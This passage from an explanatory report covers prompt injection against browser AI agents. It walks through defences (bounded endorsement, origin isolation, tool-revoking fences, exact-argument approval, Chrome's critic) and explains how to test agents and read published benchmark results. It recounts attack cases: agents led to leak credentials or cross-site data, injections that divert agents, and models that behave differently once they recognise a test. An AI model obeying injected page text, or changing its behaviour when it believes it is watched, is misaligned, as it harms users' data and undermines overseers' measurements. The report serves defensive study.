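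Choudhary and colleagues call this bounded endorsement. As in the earlier formulas, let *u* stand for everything trusted, now including the trusted parts of the page, and let *p* stand for the untrusted text. The function *e* extracts the permitted information from *p*, and *g* uses it to construct an action. For every possible *p*, the agent's action must satisfy

*A*(*u*, *p*) = *g*(*u*, *e*(*p*))

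The system has to fix both functions using *u* alone. For Bob's task, *e*(*p*) is the text of the review, which can be called *v*, and

*g*(*u*, *v*) = type *v* into Description

The review affects what the agent types but not which field it types into. The formula implies the relaxed form of noninterference described earlier, with *e* in place of *f*. A programmer does not have to define *e* for every task in advance, because the deciding model writes a new one at each step from trusted information.

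#### Copying the review

Bob's task would run as follows.

1. A browser extension covers the review and the advertisement with numbered blocks. Suppose the review is block 7.
2. The deciding model sees the covered page and writes a program that requests the exact text of block 7 and types it into Description.
3. A separate query model sees block 7 and the question, but not Bob's request or the rest of the page. It returns the text, and the program receives only a reference to it.
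4. A grounding model receives the covered page and an instruction to find the Description field. It returns the position of the field without seeing the review.
5. Ordinary software checks that the position belongs to an editable field, then inserts the text.
6. The extension covers the text in the Description field, so the deciding model does not read it at the next step.

The reference solves the problem that UCM had with free text. The program can move the review into a field or compare it with a fixed phrase, but cannot use the review's words as a button's name. Bob gets his exact copy without having to approve it, and the instruction about Title appears in the Description field as ordinary text.

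#### Protecting the click target

The fourth step meets a second requirement, which Choudhary and colleagues call grounding integrity. If *a* is the chosen action and *d* is the object it should affect, then for every *p*

*target*(*a*, *p*) = *d*

CaMeL-CUA failed this requirement when it clicked the wrong post's downvote button. Secure-CUA's grounding model never receives the untrusted text or images, so they cannot mislead it in that way.

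It could still make an ordinary mistake. Title is also an editable field, so the software's check would not catch a click there. Choudhary and colleagues' proof therefore assumes that grounding is accurate. It also assumes that the extension covers everything an attacker controls and that the supporting software works correctly. Under these assumptions, if both requirements hold at each step, they hold for the whole run, even if the attacker changes the page in response to the agent's actions.

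Each block on the covered page still shows what kind of element it covers and roughly how long the hidden text is. An attacker can choose that length, so the equation holds exactly only if the system treats this information as permitted. This lets the attacker convey far less than a readable sentence would.

Answers can still be false under bounded endorsement. The query model reads the review, so an injection could make it return different text, which the agent would then type into Description. If Bob asked for the review that mentioned the lining, an incorrect answer of "true" could still make the agent select the wrong review.

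#### Performance without attacks

Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA on 400 WebArena tasks from a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and GitLab. They ran each task five times with each of three models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of the tasks on average, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for CaMeL-CUA.

None of these runs contained an attack, so they show only how much ordinary work each agent could do. The argument that Secure-CUA is secure relies on its design and proof. The proof assumes that the labels and software are free of errors, which attacks on the working system could reveal.

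The average also combines very different results for different models. With Gemini, Secure-CUA did better than the undefended agent on all four sites, including by 20.4 percentage points on the shop's administration pages. Its worst result was with Claude Opus 5, where it did 13.4 points worse than the undefended agent on one site. The researchers suggest that dividing the work between several models may have helped on crowded pages.

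Planning one step at a time did better than CaMeL-CUA in this comparison, but some of the gap may come from the planning model, because CaMeL-CUA used the older GPT-5 to write its plans. CaMeL-CUA also had only one plan for each task, and Foerster and colleagues had found that extra attempts helped it considerably.

Secure-CUA used 10.3% more tokens than the undefended agent and took about three times as long, averaging seven minutes per task. It sent 11 questions per task to the query model and requested free text for 47.6% of them. Tasks like Bob's are therefore common in this benchmark, and UCM's typed answers alone would not cover them.

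Secure-CUA also relied on labelling rules that the researchers wrote by hand. The forum needed 18 rules, the shop 24 and GitLab 66. The shop's administration pages, where Bob would edit his product, needed 123. These pages contain customers' names, addresses, orders, reviews and search terms, and the proof requires the rules to cover all text that an attacker could have written.

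## Limiting what the agent can do after reading a page

Page text can still mislead an agent after filtering, marking, training and masking, and the harm depends on what the agent can access and do. If an agent is misled into passing on private data but can only write a summary for its user, the data reaches only that user. If it can open web addresses, it can send out whatever is already in its context. If it works in the user's own browser, where the user is logged in to email and a bank, it can also collect more data from those accounts.

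Telling the agent not to send anything is weak protection, because the instruction is more text for the model to weigh against the page. A program between the model and its tools can refuse the action whatever the model has read. Saxton's small program does this, and so does Prismata when it blocks a control. In minutes published by the web standards body W3C (2025), one participant similarly said that people trust browsers to act for them, but browsers are deterministic and agents are not.

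In June 2026, the security firm LayerX disclosed an attack on agents whose protection depended on the model. Its testers got six of them to copy a user's login credentials from a work account and send them to an attacker. The six were ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. None flagged the theft as a violation of its rules (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

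LayerX had notified Anthropic in January 2026 and the other companies in October 2025. According to the firm, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller companies did not respond. LayerX demonstrated the attack in a controlled environment but gives no success rate. Still, an agent without access to the work account could not have copied the credentials, even if the page misled it.

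### The same-origin policy

Ordinary browsers have enforced a limit of this kind since 1995 through the same-origin policy, which stops scripts on one site from reading or changing another site's pages. An origin is a scheme (such as http or https), a host name and a port number, and all three must match for two pages to share one. Scripts on a malicious page therefore cannot read the balance from a bank page open in another tab. The policy also separates a page from an iframe that comes from another origin.

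The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users, who can read an account number in one tab and type it into another. A browser agent has much the same freedom, because the browser may let it read both pages and type into either. A stranger's text on one page may therefore lead the agent to do something that a script on that page could not.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined how seven products handle this. They built test pages that each contained a different fact about a fictional person, Alice. For example, they wrote on the main page that she liked cats, and in an iframe from another origin that she liked horses. If an agent included horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read the iframe. They ran the tests by hand in January and February 2026 and repeated each failed request at least three times in a new chat.

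| Product | Reads iframes from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into pages when the user asks | Uses past chats across tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | Asks to switch to agent mode | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in auto browse | Yes |
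| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |

The products also differed in what they could read and run. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome read text the user had typed into a password field, even though the screen showed only dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own JavaScript in any page or iframe, because it is a browser extension with permission to access every site.

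Some of these restrictions came from the software and others from the model's refusals. Firefox includes only the outer page's text in its model's prompt, so the model cannot read iframes. Comet, Chrome and Claude for Chrome could type into a page but refused when the instruction came from the page itself. The researchers could not always tell which kind of restriction they had found. The difference matters because a cleverer injection might overcome a refusal, but it cannot give the model text that the browser never supplied.

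### How one site's text can reach another site's data

To steal data from another site, an attacker needs an injection that works, an agent that has access to the data, and a way for the agent to put the data where the attacker can read it. Atlas in agent mode, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet all had the necessary access. Edge could read other tabs but could not type into pages, so it had no obvious way to send the attacker what it had read.

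Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the whole attack on Atlas with a simplified injection. In one version, a malicious page obtained the contents of an iframe from another origin. This has limited practical use because sites with private data often refuse to load inside other sites' pages, or load without the cookies that identify the user. In the other version, a malicious iframe obtained the contents of the page around it. This is more worrying because an advertisement on an email site could be such an iframe.

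The researchers found no working injection for the other three products, but they tried only a simple one. They conclude that the same-origin policy in these browsers is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The same access would let text on one site make the agent submit a form on another. Chat memory creates a risk even without an injection. A phishing page could give a false phone number for the user's bank, and the agent could repeat it weeks later without recalling where it came from.

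Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection. Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work. Anthropic and Firefox did not reply.

#### Measured leaks

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often agents leak data between sites. In each run, an agent did a task on an imitation site that held private data, such as a bank or a pharmacy. It then visited a page on an imitation of another site, such as Reddit or GitHub, where an injection asked for that data. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact data requested into that page.

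Atlas, running GPT-5.5, had 99 leaks in 150 test runs, three for each of 50 pairs of site types. Three runs are too few to compare one pair with another, but overall, leaks were common when an injection was present.

Leaks also occurred without an attacker. The researchers embedded a private page in another site's page and asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to write a summary of everything on the page into a text box. It copied the private data every time. They saw no leaks when the agent visited two separate pages with no injection in either.

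Their remedy, SOPGuard, records the origin of everything the agent reads and carries that record over to whatever the agent writes. If the agent tries to write data from one origin into a page from another, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. In their tests, it reduced the leak rate to zero and increased running time by 2% to 6%.

#### Harm within one site

Keeping origins apart does not prevent every leak. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that an injection could make an agent post a customer's account details in a public comment on the same shop's site. Separation also hinders legitimate work, such as copying laptop specifications from several shops into a note-taking app.

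The SPIDES system relies on site owners to label each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and to specify which sites may receive it. It hides untrusted and confidential text from the agent until the agent asks to see it. If any untrusted text has influenced the agent, the user must approve its clicks and form submissions on sites where the user may have an account.

The researchers compared the systems on 56 attacks, using five models. They let the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text, which is a harsher test than a real injection. Between 53% and 73% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and none succeeded against SPIDES. SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of ordinary tasks. Like UCM, it depends on correct labels for its security.

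### Revoking tools at the first untrusted read

Dongol's fence theorem holds even if the model ignores trust labels, because a fence works by taking tools away. He assumes that a program called a monitor allows or refuses every tool call and every read of untrusted text. A fence is a rule in the monitor that revokes certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted text.

Dongol proves that if the fence revokes every tool an injection could call, and nothing ever restores them, then an injection can reveal only secrets that the reference agent, which never obeys untrusted text, would also reveal. Under the assumptions below, this holds for every plan, even if the model obeys every instruction it reads.

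The proof splits the agent's run at the first untrusted read. Before that read, the context contains no injection. After it, any injected call needs a revoked tool, so the monitor refuses the call without any sign the attacker can see. The refusal delays the plan's next step but does not change it. The attacker therefore receives the same messages, in the same order, as the reference agent would have sent.

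In the email-summary example, the monitor revokes the tool for fetching web pages when the agent opens the email. The model may still try to send the account number to the attacker's address, but the monitor blocks the request. The agent can finish the summary without that tool.

#### Early and late revocation

A plan can also revoke a tool in a separate step, but that step can come too late. Dongol compares three places to put the step, using a tool that sends messages as the example. For the email summary, the three placements have the following results.

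| Order of steps | What an injection in the email could send out |
|---|---|
| Revoke the tool, read the email, look up the account number | Nothing |
| Read the email, revoke the tool, look up the account number | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Read the email, look up the account number, revoke the tool | The account number as well |

The model may follow the injection at any point after it reads the email, so leaving the tool available for even one more step is enough for a leak. Revoking the tool just before the agent handles the secret leaves anything the agent kept from an earlier session exposed until then.

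Early revocation removes some of the agent's abilities. For example, an agent that has to reply to the email cannot do so without its sending tool. The theorem does not measure this loss, because the reference agent works under the same monitor and loses the tool too. A monitor that refused every call would count as perfectly secure, so builders have to measure task completion separately.

Restoring the tool for the next task is safe only if the agent starts a new session that clears everything the model retained from untrusted text. If the old email is still in the context, the model can follow the instructions in it as soon as the tool is available again. Dongol proves a version of the theorem for agents that clear their context this way between tasks.

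#### Assumptions and exclusions

The theorem covers injections that each trigger a single tool call. An injected program that overwrites a value in the agent's memory could still leak data if the plan later sends that value. The theorem also requires that the model's decision about when to obey an injection not depend on a secret or on the monitor's refusals. It assumes the attacker can see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing, and it does not count a difference in the number of messages as a leak by itself.

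Like Dongol's result on marking, the theorem does not cover harmful acts that leak nothing. An injection that makes an agent delete a file or order a product reveals no secret, so the agent can still count as secure. A fence that covered the file-deletion tool would block the deletion, but the proof covers only leaks.

It also does not cover tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, or agents that choose every step as they go. Those agents have no plan fixed in advance, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. A monitor can still stop them from using revoked tools, but the page can influence how they use the tools that remain.

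A strict fence would hamper a browser agent in any case, because the agent reads a page before almost every click. For example, an agent that checks the price of a bin subscription and then subscribes has to act on the page it has just read. The builder could revoke the agent's email and file access but still let it click. The theorem would then cover only injections that call the revoked tools.

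### Chrome's published design

Chrome's agent has to keep clicking after it reads a page, so Google limits which actions it can take and where. Parker described the design in December 2025. The planning model reads the page and proposes an action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects the action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries again. After repeated failures, the planning model returns control to the user.

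The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so instructions on the page should not reach it. Parker does not list what that metadata includes. It could include a button's name or the text the planner wants to type, which a stranger may have written, so the protection depends partly on how well Chrome filters these details. The critic also has too little information to notice some errors. If the user asks for the cheapest subscription and the page gives a false price, clicking "subscribe" still appears to match the request.

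The second limit applies to origins. For each task, a gating function with no access to untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant. Chrome sorts these into read-only origins, whose pages the agent can read, and read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. Chrome does not show the agent iframes from any other origin. If the planner proposes visiting a new origin, a variant of the critic checks whether that origin is relevant before the page loads. A web address can carry private data to an attacker, so ordinary software limits model-generated addresses to known, public ones.

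These limits confine a misled agent to the sites in its task. They would not stop it from posting private details on one of those sites, a gap that Zverev and colleagues identified in origin checks generally. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Google has not explained how Chrome decides what is relevant or how well that decision withstands malicious input. Parker gives no attack success rates for the critic or the origin sets.

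Parker also says the first version tracked only the read-writable set. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a few weeks later that Chrome's agent read iframes from other origins, though Chrome could also have classified their test iframes as relevant to the task.

Google launched the agent as auto browse on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same critic and said that the agent is limited to relevant origins. It does not distinguish between read-only and read-writable origins, so it is unclear whether Chrome now enforces both sets. It also says that Chrome's history labels pages the agent visited in the background. For businesses, Google has extended its data-loss controls to agents, so an agent cannot export data that its user has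 no right to export.

### User confirmation

Chrome also asks the user to approve some actions. Ordinary software requests approval before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites. The agent also needs permission to sign in with a saved password, which the model never receives. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a payment or a message, which suggests that Chrome has to use judgement to recognise these actions and may miss some. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that users in India, where Google introduced auto browse in October 2026, must also approve sensitive actions.

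LayerX recommends asking the user before the agent reads data from a logged-in account. Asking only when the agent signs in would not have protected the work account in LayerX's test, because the user was already logged in.

#### Approving a tool and approving exact arguments

A request for approval also has to specify what the user is approving. Dongol gives the example of an agent that reads an email, shows Alice a reply and sends it once she agrees. Suppose her approval lets the agent use the sending tool once, with any content. The email contains an injection, and the model obeys it after Alice approves but before the agent sends her reply. The monitor allows the injected call, so the attacker receives Alice's private data. That call also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks her reply.

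If Alice instead approves the exact recipient and text, the monitor compares each attempted call with those arguments. An injection can then send only the reply that Alice approved. Dongol proves that this prevents added leaks for any injection that uses the sending tool, as long as the model eventually stops obeying injections. Unlike a fence on the sending tool, this check still lets Alice reply after reading the email.

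Exact approval still leaks a little information to an attacker who can measure when the reply is sent. If the private data is identical to Alice's reply, the monitor allows the injected call and the reply goes out one step early. Otherwise, the monitor refuses the call and the reply goes out at its planned step. The attacker could therefore learn whether they match. This matters little for a long secret, but it could confirm a guess about a short one.

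Exact arguments are harder to define for a browser agent. A click's only argument is a button's identifier, which does not show what the click will do, so approving "click this button" is close to approving the click tool for any use. A useful approval request would show the message and its recipient, or the item, price and payee. Ordinary software should take these details from the data the browser is about to send, because an injection could influence the model's description of the action.

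#### How reliably people check requests

Even an approval request that shows the exact action protects only a user who can spot an error in it. Someone paying a regular supplier might approve a payment with the right name and amount without noticing that an attacker had changed the bank account number.

Frequent requests for approval make users more likely to approve carelessly. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which users often failed to notice warnings, and repeated prompts led to less secure behaviour. Some products also let users turn the requests off. Claude for Chrome has an "Act without asking" setting, which the two researchers used in their tests.

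Stronger limits can require more user approvals. With default settings, SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task and SOPGuard required 0.22, but SOPGuard let through more than half of the attacks. Zverev and colleagues assumed a user who approves every harmless request and refuses every unsafe one. Real users would probably approve some unsafe actions, letting attacks through SPIDES, and the chance of this would grow with the number of requests.

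The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab has proposed using a machine-learning model to predict which permissions a user would grant, so that the agent interrupts people less often. However, a wrong prediction could let an unsafe action go ahead without anyone seeing it.

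## Testing a context builder and reading published results

The agents tested in published work rarely match a builder's own agent in every way that matters, such as which text the converter keeps, which model reads it and which actions the software allows. The builder therefore has to test the finished agent. Much of this testing requires no attacks, only checking which text reaches the model and what changes when it does.

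### Tracing text from the page to the model

The tester first saves the exact input that the model receives at each step, including labels, role tags and images. The tester should copy this input just before it reaches the model, because an earlier log would still contain text that a filter later removed or that the builder cut from a long page.

The record also needs the model's version and settings, which can change without the tester noticing. The security firm Gray Swan runs injection tests on Anthropic's models, and it found that some runs labelled "without thinking" had in fact let the model reason before acting. A default setting in Anthropic's interface had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives corrected figures. (A system card is a developer's account of its tests on a new model.)

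Next, the tester makes a private copy of a typical page and plants canaries in it, which are random codes that contain no instructions. Each channel has a different code: a visible paragraph, a visitor's comment, an iframe, white text, an element hidden with `display: none`, an image's alt text, a source-code comment, the page's metadata and a header. The tester then searches the saved input for the codes and checks the screenshots by eye. One code should go near the bottom of a long page and another in content that a script adds late, because a converter can miss either place.

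This check often corrects a builder's assumptions. For example, someone who relies on the accessibility tree to keep out hidden text would find that the code in white lettering was still in the context. The check also affects how to interpret every later result, because an agent will appear to resist text that never reached its model. Anthropic deals with this in its browser tests by selecting environments where the model always encounters the attack.

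### Measuring what the text changes

A random code cannot mislead the agent, so the tester next replaces it with a harmless false detail. On a copy of the council page, the visible price could stay at £52 while one hidden channel gives £47. The tester asks the agent the same question about the clean page and the altered one. The true price must stay visible, because an agent that found only £47 on the page would be right to report it.

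One run of each version proves little, because the model's output varies. The tester runs both versions repeatedly, resetting the site and clearing the agent's memory each time. A third version, with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the same place, helps separate the effect of the false price from that of extra text.

| Planted text in the saved input? | Agent's behaviour | Likely meaning |
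|---|---|---|
| No | Same as on the clean page | The converter removed the text, so the run says nothing about the model |
| No | Different | Chance, or a fault in the test |
| Yes | Same | The text had no visible effect in this run |
| Yes | Different | The text may have had an effect, which more runs can confirm |

If the agent never reports £47 in *n* runs, we can be 95% confident that the true rate at which it does so is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*. After 20 such runs, the rate could still be as high as 14%, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to 1%.

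For each run, the tester records the answer, the actions the agent attempted, the actions it completed, and any technical failure in separate columns. Counting a crash as resistance would repeat the problem with the longest page forms in Khodayari and colleagues' experiment. A program should inspect the site afterwards to check which actions the agent completed, since the agent's own account may be wrong. The tester also measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with nothing planted on the page.

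To test whether a page can redirect the agent, the tester has to plant an instruction in the page's text. It is safer to take that instruction from a published benchmark, run on isolated copies of websites with fake accounts, than to write a new attack.

### Starting and completing an attacker's goal

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind, built from working copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum. The attacker can write only what an ordinary user could, such as a post or an issue report, and cannot change the page's layout. The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, including deleting a project, changing the user's email address and giving a stranger access to private code. Combining each goal with two simple user tasks and two ways of delivering the injection gives 84 test cases.

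WASP measures each stage of an attack separately. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the injection diverted it from the user's task. A program then inspects the site to see whether the agent completed the attacker's goal, and another program checks whether the agent still did what the user asked.

| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
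|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, accessibility tree | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tree sent as tool output | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| OpenAI o1, tree sent as tool output | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |

The third row shows why a tester needs all three columns. With page text arriving as tool output, GPT-4o-mini never completed an attacker's goal, but the injection still diverted it in more than half the cases. It also finished fewer than a third of the users' tasks, so the attackers' zero success rate reflects the model's poor ability to complete tasks rather than resistance to injection.

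Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand in one set of cases and found that its first step served the attacker almost half the time. It then often clicked on something irrelevant or returned to the user's task. The researchers call this failure to complete attacks "security through incompetence". The attackers' goals usually took several steps, while the users' tasks were deliberately easy, so the benchmark's design explains part of the gap between starting and completing an attack.

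These agents could complete only 2% to 21% of a set of ordinary WebArena tasks on the same two kinds of site. The undefended agents in Choudhary and colleagues' 2026 tests completed about 55% of their WebArena tasks, so builders can no longer count on a misled agent to fail. But Nikolić and colleagues found that newer models resist WASP's original injections very well, so readers can learn little about a current model from a low score on them.

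The 2025 results are still useful evidence that small changes to an agent matter. Moving o1's operating instructions from the system message to the developer message lowered the share of diverted runs from 85.7% to 58.3%. Adding a labelled screenshot to GPT-4o's accessibility tree raised that agent's share from 32.1% to 42.9%. The model and the attack stayed the same in both comparisons. This is why it makes sense to repeat the whole test after any change to the model or the converter, even one that seems cosmetic.

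Injections can also be more effective when they mention the user's task. Against Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a warning in its instructions, these injections diverted the agent in 50.0% of cases, compared with 32.1% for generic ones. A test that uses only generic text will probably make an agent look safer than it is on a site where strangers can guess what visitors come to do.

### Searching for attacks nobody has listed

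WASP's designers chose the pages and wrote the injections themselves, so the benchmark covers only the attacks they thought of. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues) automates the search for attacks and adapts it to the agent under test. It found 44 distinct attacks across four web applications, ten attacker objectives, three models and two agent designs. Three of these attacks spanned more than one application, which WASP cannot test because its sites are isolated. Another was a phishing scenario aimed specifically at agents.

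The search found 44 attacks, and the three that cross applications are direct evidence that agents can carry one site's influence into another. The 44 is a count, not a success rate, and a longer search would probably have found more. A fixed benchmark is better for comparing two versions of an agent, since both face the same text, while an adaptive search is better at finding weaknesses that the fixed set misses. Marking looked strong against fixed attacks but failed against adaptive ones, so a builder who can run only the fixed set should treat a good score as provisional.

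### Browser results from Anthropic

Anthropic publishes injection results for its models in browsers, with and without safeguards. The figures without safeguards went from 8.0% to 31.5% to 3.70%, but the test changed along the way, so they don't show one model line getting worse and then better.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Of the attacks the model encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the safeguards of the time, and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

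Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a different test, with attacks by professional testers in 129 environments and ten attempts in each. The agent ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can operate a browser. The safeguards, called auto mode, combine probes that look for injections in incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In September, Anthropic replaced this test with one of 110 environments.

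| Model | Test | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker | 8.0% | – | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | September 2026 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |

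The 2026 rows come from runs in which the model could reason before acting. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same test in July, so their rates of 31.5% and 3.70% can be compared fairly. The unit still matters, because in the same runs attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts but 8.5% of scenarios. General ability is evidently a poor guide to resistance, since Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did better than both Opus models at 0.93% of attempts, while the more capable Mythos 5 stood at 29.7%.

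#### What zero successes can establish

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic title, but the article reports zero successful attacks only with auto mode on. Attempts within one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count the 129 scenarios than the 1,290 attempts. With 95% confidence, zero successes then means that attacks would succeed in less than about 2.3% of scenarios. If all the attempts were independent, the limit would be about 0.23% of attempts. Both limits apply only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test.

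Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the action classifier independently. The two layers check different things, but text that makes a harmful action look like part of the user's task could fool both. The browser results don't separate the effects of the two layers, so they don't show how independent the failures are. They also omit how many ordinary tasks auto mode interrupted, which a builder would need to know before copying the design.

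Testers developed the September attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and used them unchanged on the newer ones. An attacker who worked directly on a newer model would probably do better.

### When the test changes and the model does not

Anthropic's coding tests show how much the results depend on the attacker. For all the results below, Gray Swan tested Opus 5 with reasoning enabled on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts in each.

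| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, original attacker | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% |
| September, original attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |

Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic regards the test with this attacker as a stress test, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and had far more attempts than a real one would get. That is a reasonable objection to treating 90.93% as a forecast. Still, the result shows that the 0.56% figure reflected one attacker's skill as much as the model's resistance.

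The smaller rise, from 0.56% to 2.68%, has a different cause. From September, Anthropic required outside testers to leave its misuse classifiers on. When a classifier detects cybersecurity or biology content, an older model answers instead of the new one. In the September run with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests that were sent to Opus 5 and received a valid response, so the score reflects a mixture of the two models.

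Fallback also explains most of Fable 5.1's failures in the browser. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the attack attempts, or roughly 120, and 20 of those attacks succeeded (about 17%). Fable 5.1 handled the other 920 or so itself, and eight succeeded (just under 1%). Opus 4.8 may be easier to mislead in general, or the attacks may have suited it because testers wrote them against its immediate predecessor. Either way, users of the product face the combined rate.

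Anyone reporting a result should therefore name the configuration as well as the model. This includes results for Anthropic's newest pair, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as one underlying model, with stronger misuse safeguards in Fable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

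#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Mythos 5.2's general behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the choices.

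The audit did not measure prompt injection. If a context looks like a test, the model might be more careful than usual, or it might follow an injected instruction because nothing real appears to be at stake. Builders can reduce this problem by copying pages their agent visits and leaving out obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names.

#### Comparing developers

Comparisons between companies are even harder. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's account of Opus 4.8 with the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama, and found that the four companies differ in what they disclose and where. A shared benchmark avoids some of these differences.

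### Repeated attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan built such a benchmark with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The version in the July system card has 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. Gray Swan selected its 1,130 attacks from a public contest, choosing ones that worked against several models. The scores are the chance that an attacker succeeds within one, 10 or 15 attempts.

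The comparison is somewhat uneven. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without extra safeguards, but ran the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. Models that contestants had attacked directly also tend to score worse, because the attacks were made for them. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not comparable for this reason.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

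1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Opus 5, *p* is 0.2%, so 15 attempts should give 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. The reported figure is 2.0%. The next table shows the same calculation for other models, including results from September, when Gray Swan enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
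| Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Opus 5's score rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, although the model was the same. The new scenarios and attacks probably account for some of the increase, and the fallback to older models may too. The right baseline for measuring Fable 5.1's improvement, with its score of 1.0%, is therefore 4.8%, not 2.0%.

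#### Why the reported figures are lower

In every row, the reported figure is lower than it would be if the attempts were independent. Rounding explains part of this gap when the rates are very low. Fable 5.1 had five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and 15 independent attempts at that rate would give 1.05%, very close to what Gray Swan reported. Opus 5's 0.2% in July could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, so 15 independent attempts would give between 2.2% and 3.7%, and the reported 2.0% is only slightly below that range.

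Rounding cannot explain GPT-5.6 Sol, where independence predicts 38% and the reported figure is 20.0%. The likely reason is that the model is vulnerable in some scenarios and almost immune in others. Suppose attacks succeed 14% of the time in 22% of the scenarios and never succeed in the rest. A single attempt then works 3.1% of the time on average (0.22 × 0.14). Within 15 attempts, the attacker almost always succeeds in the vulnerable scenarios and still never succeeds in the others:

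0.22 × (1 − 0.86¹⁵) ≈ 0.20

These two invented groups reproduce both of the model's scores, though other mixtures would too. When the success rate varies between scenarios, the average chance of at least one success is lower than the formula gives for the average rate.

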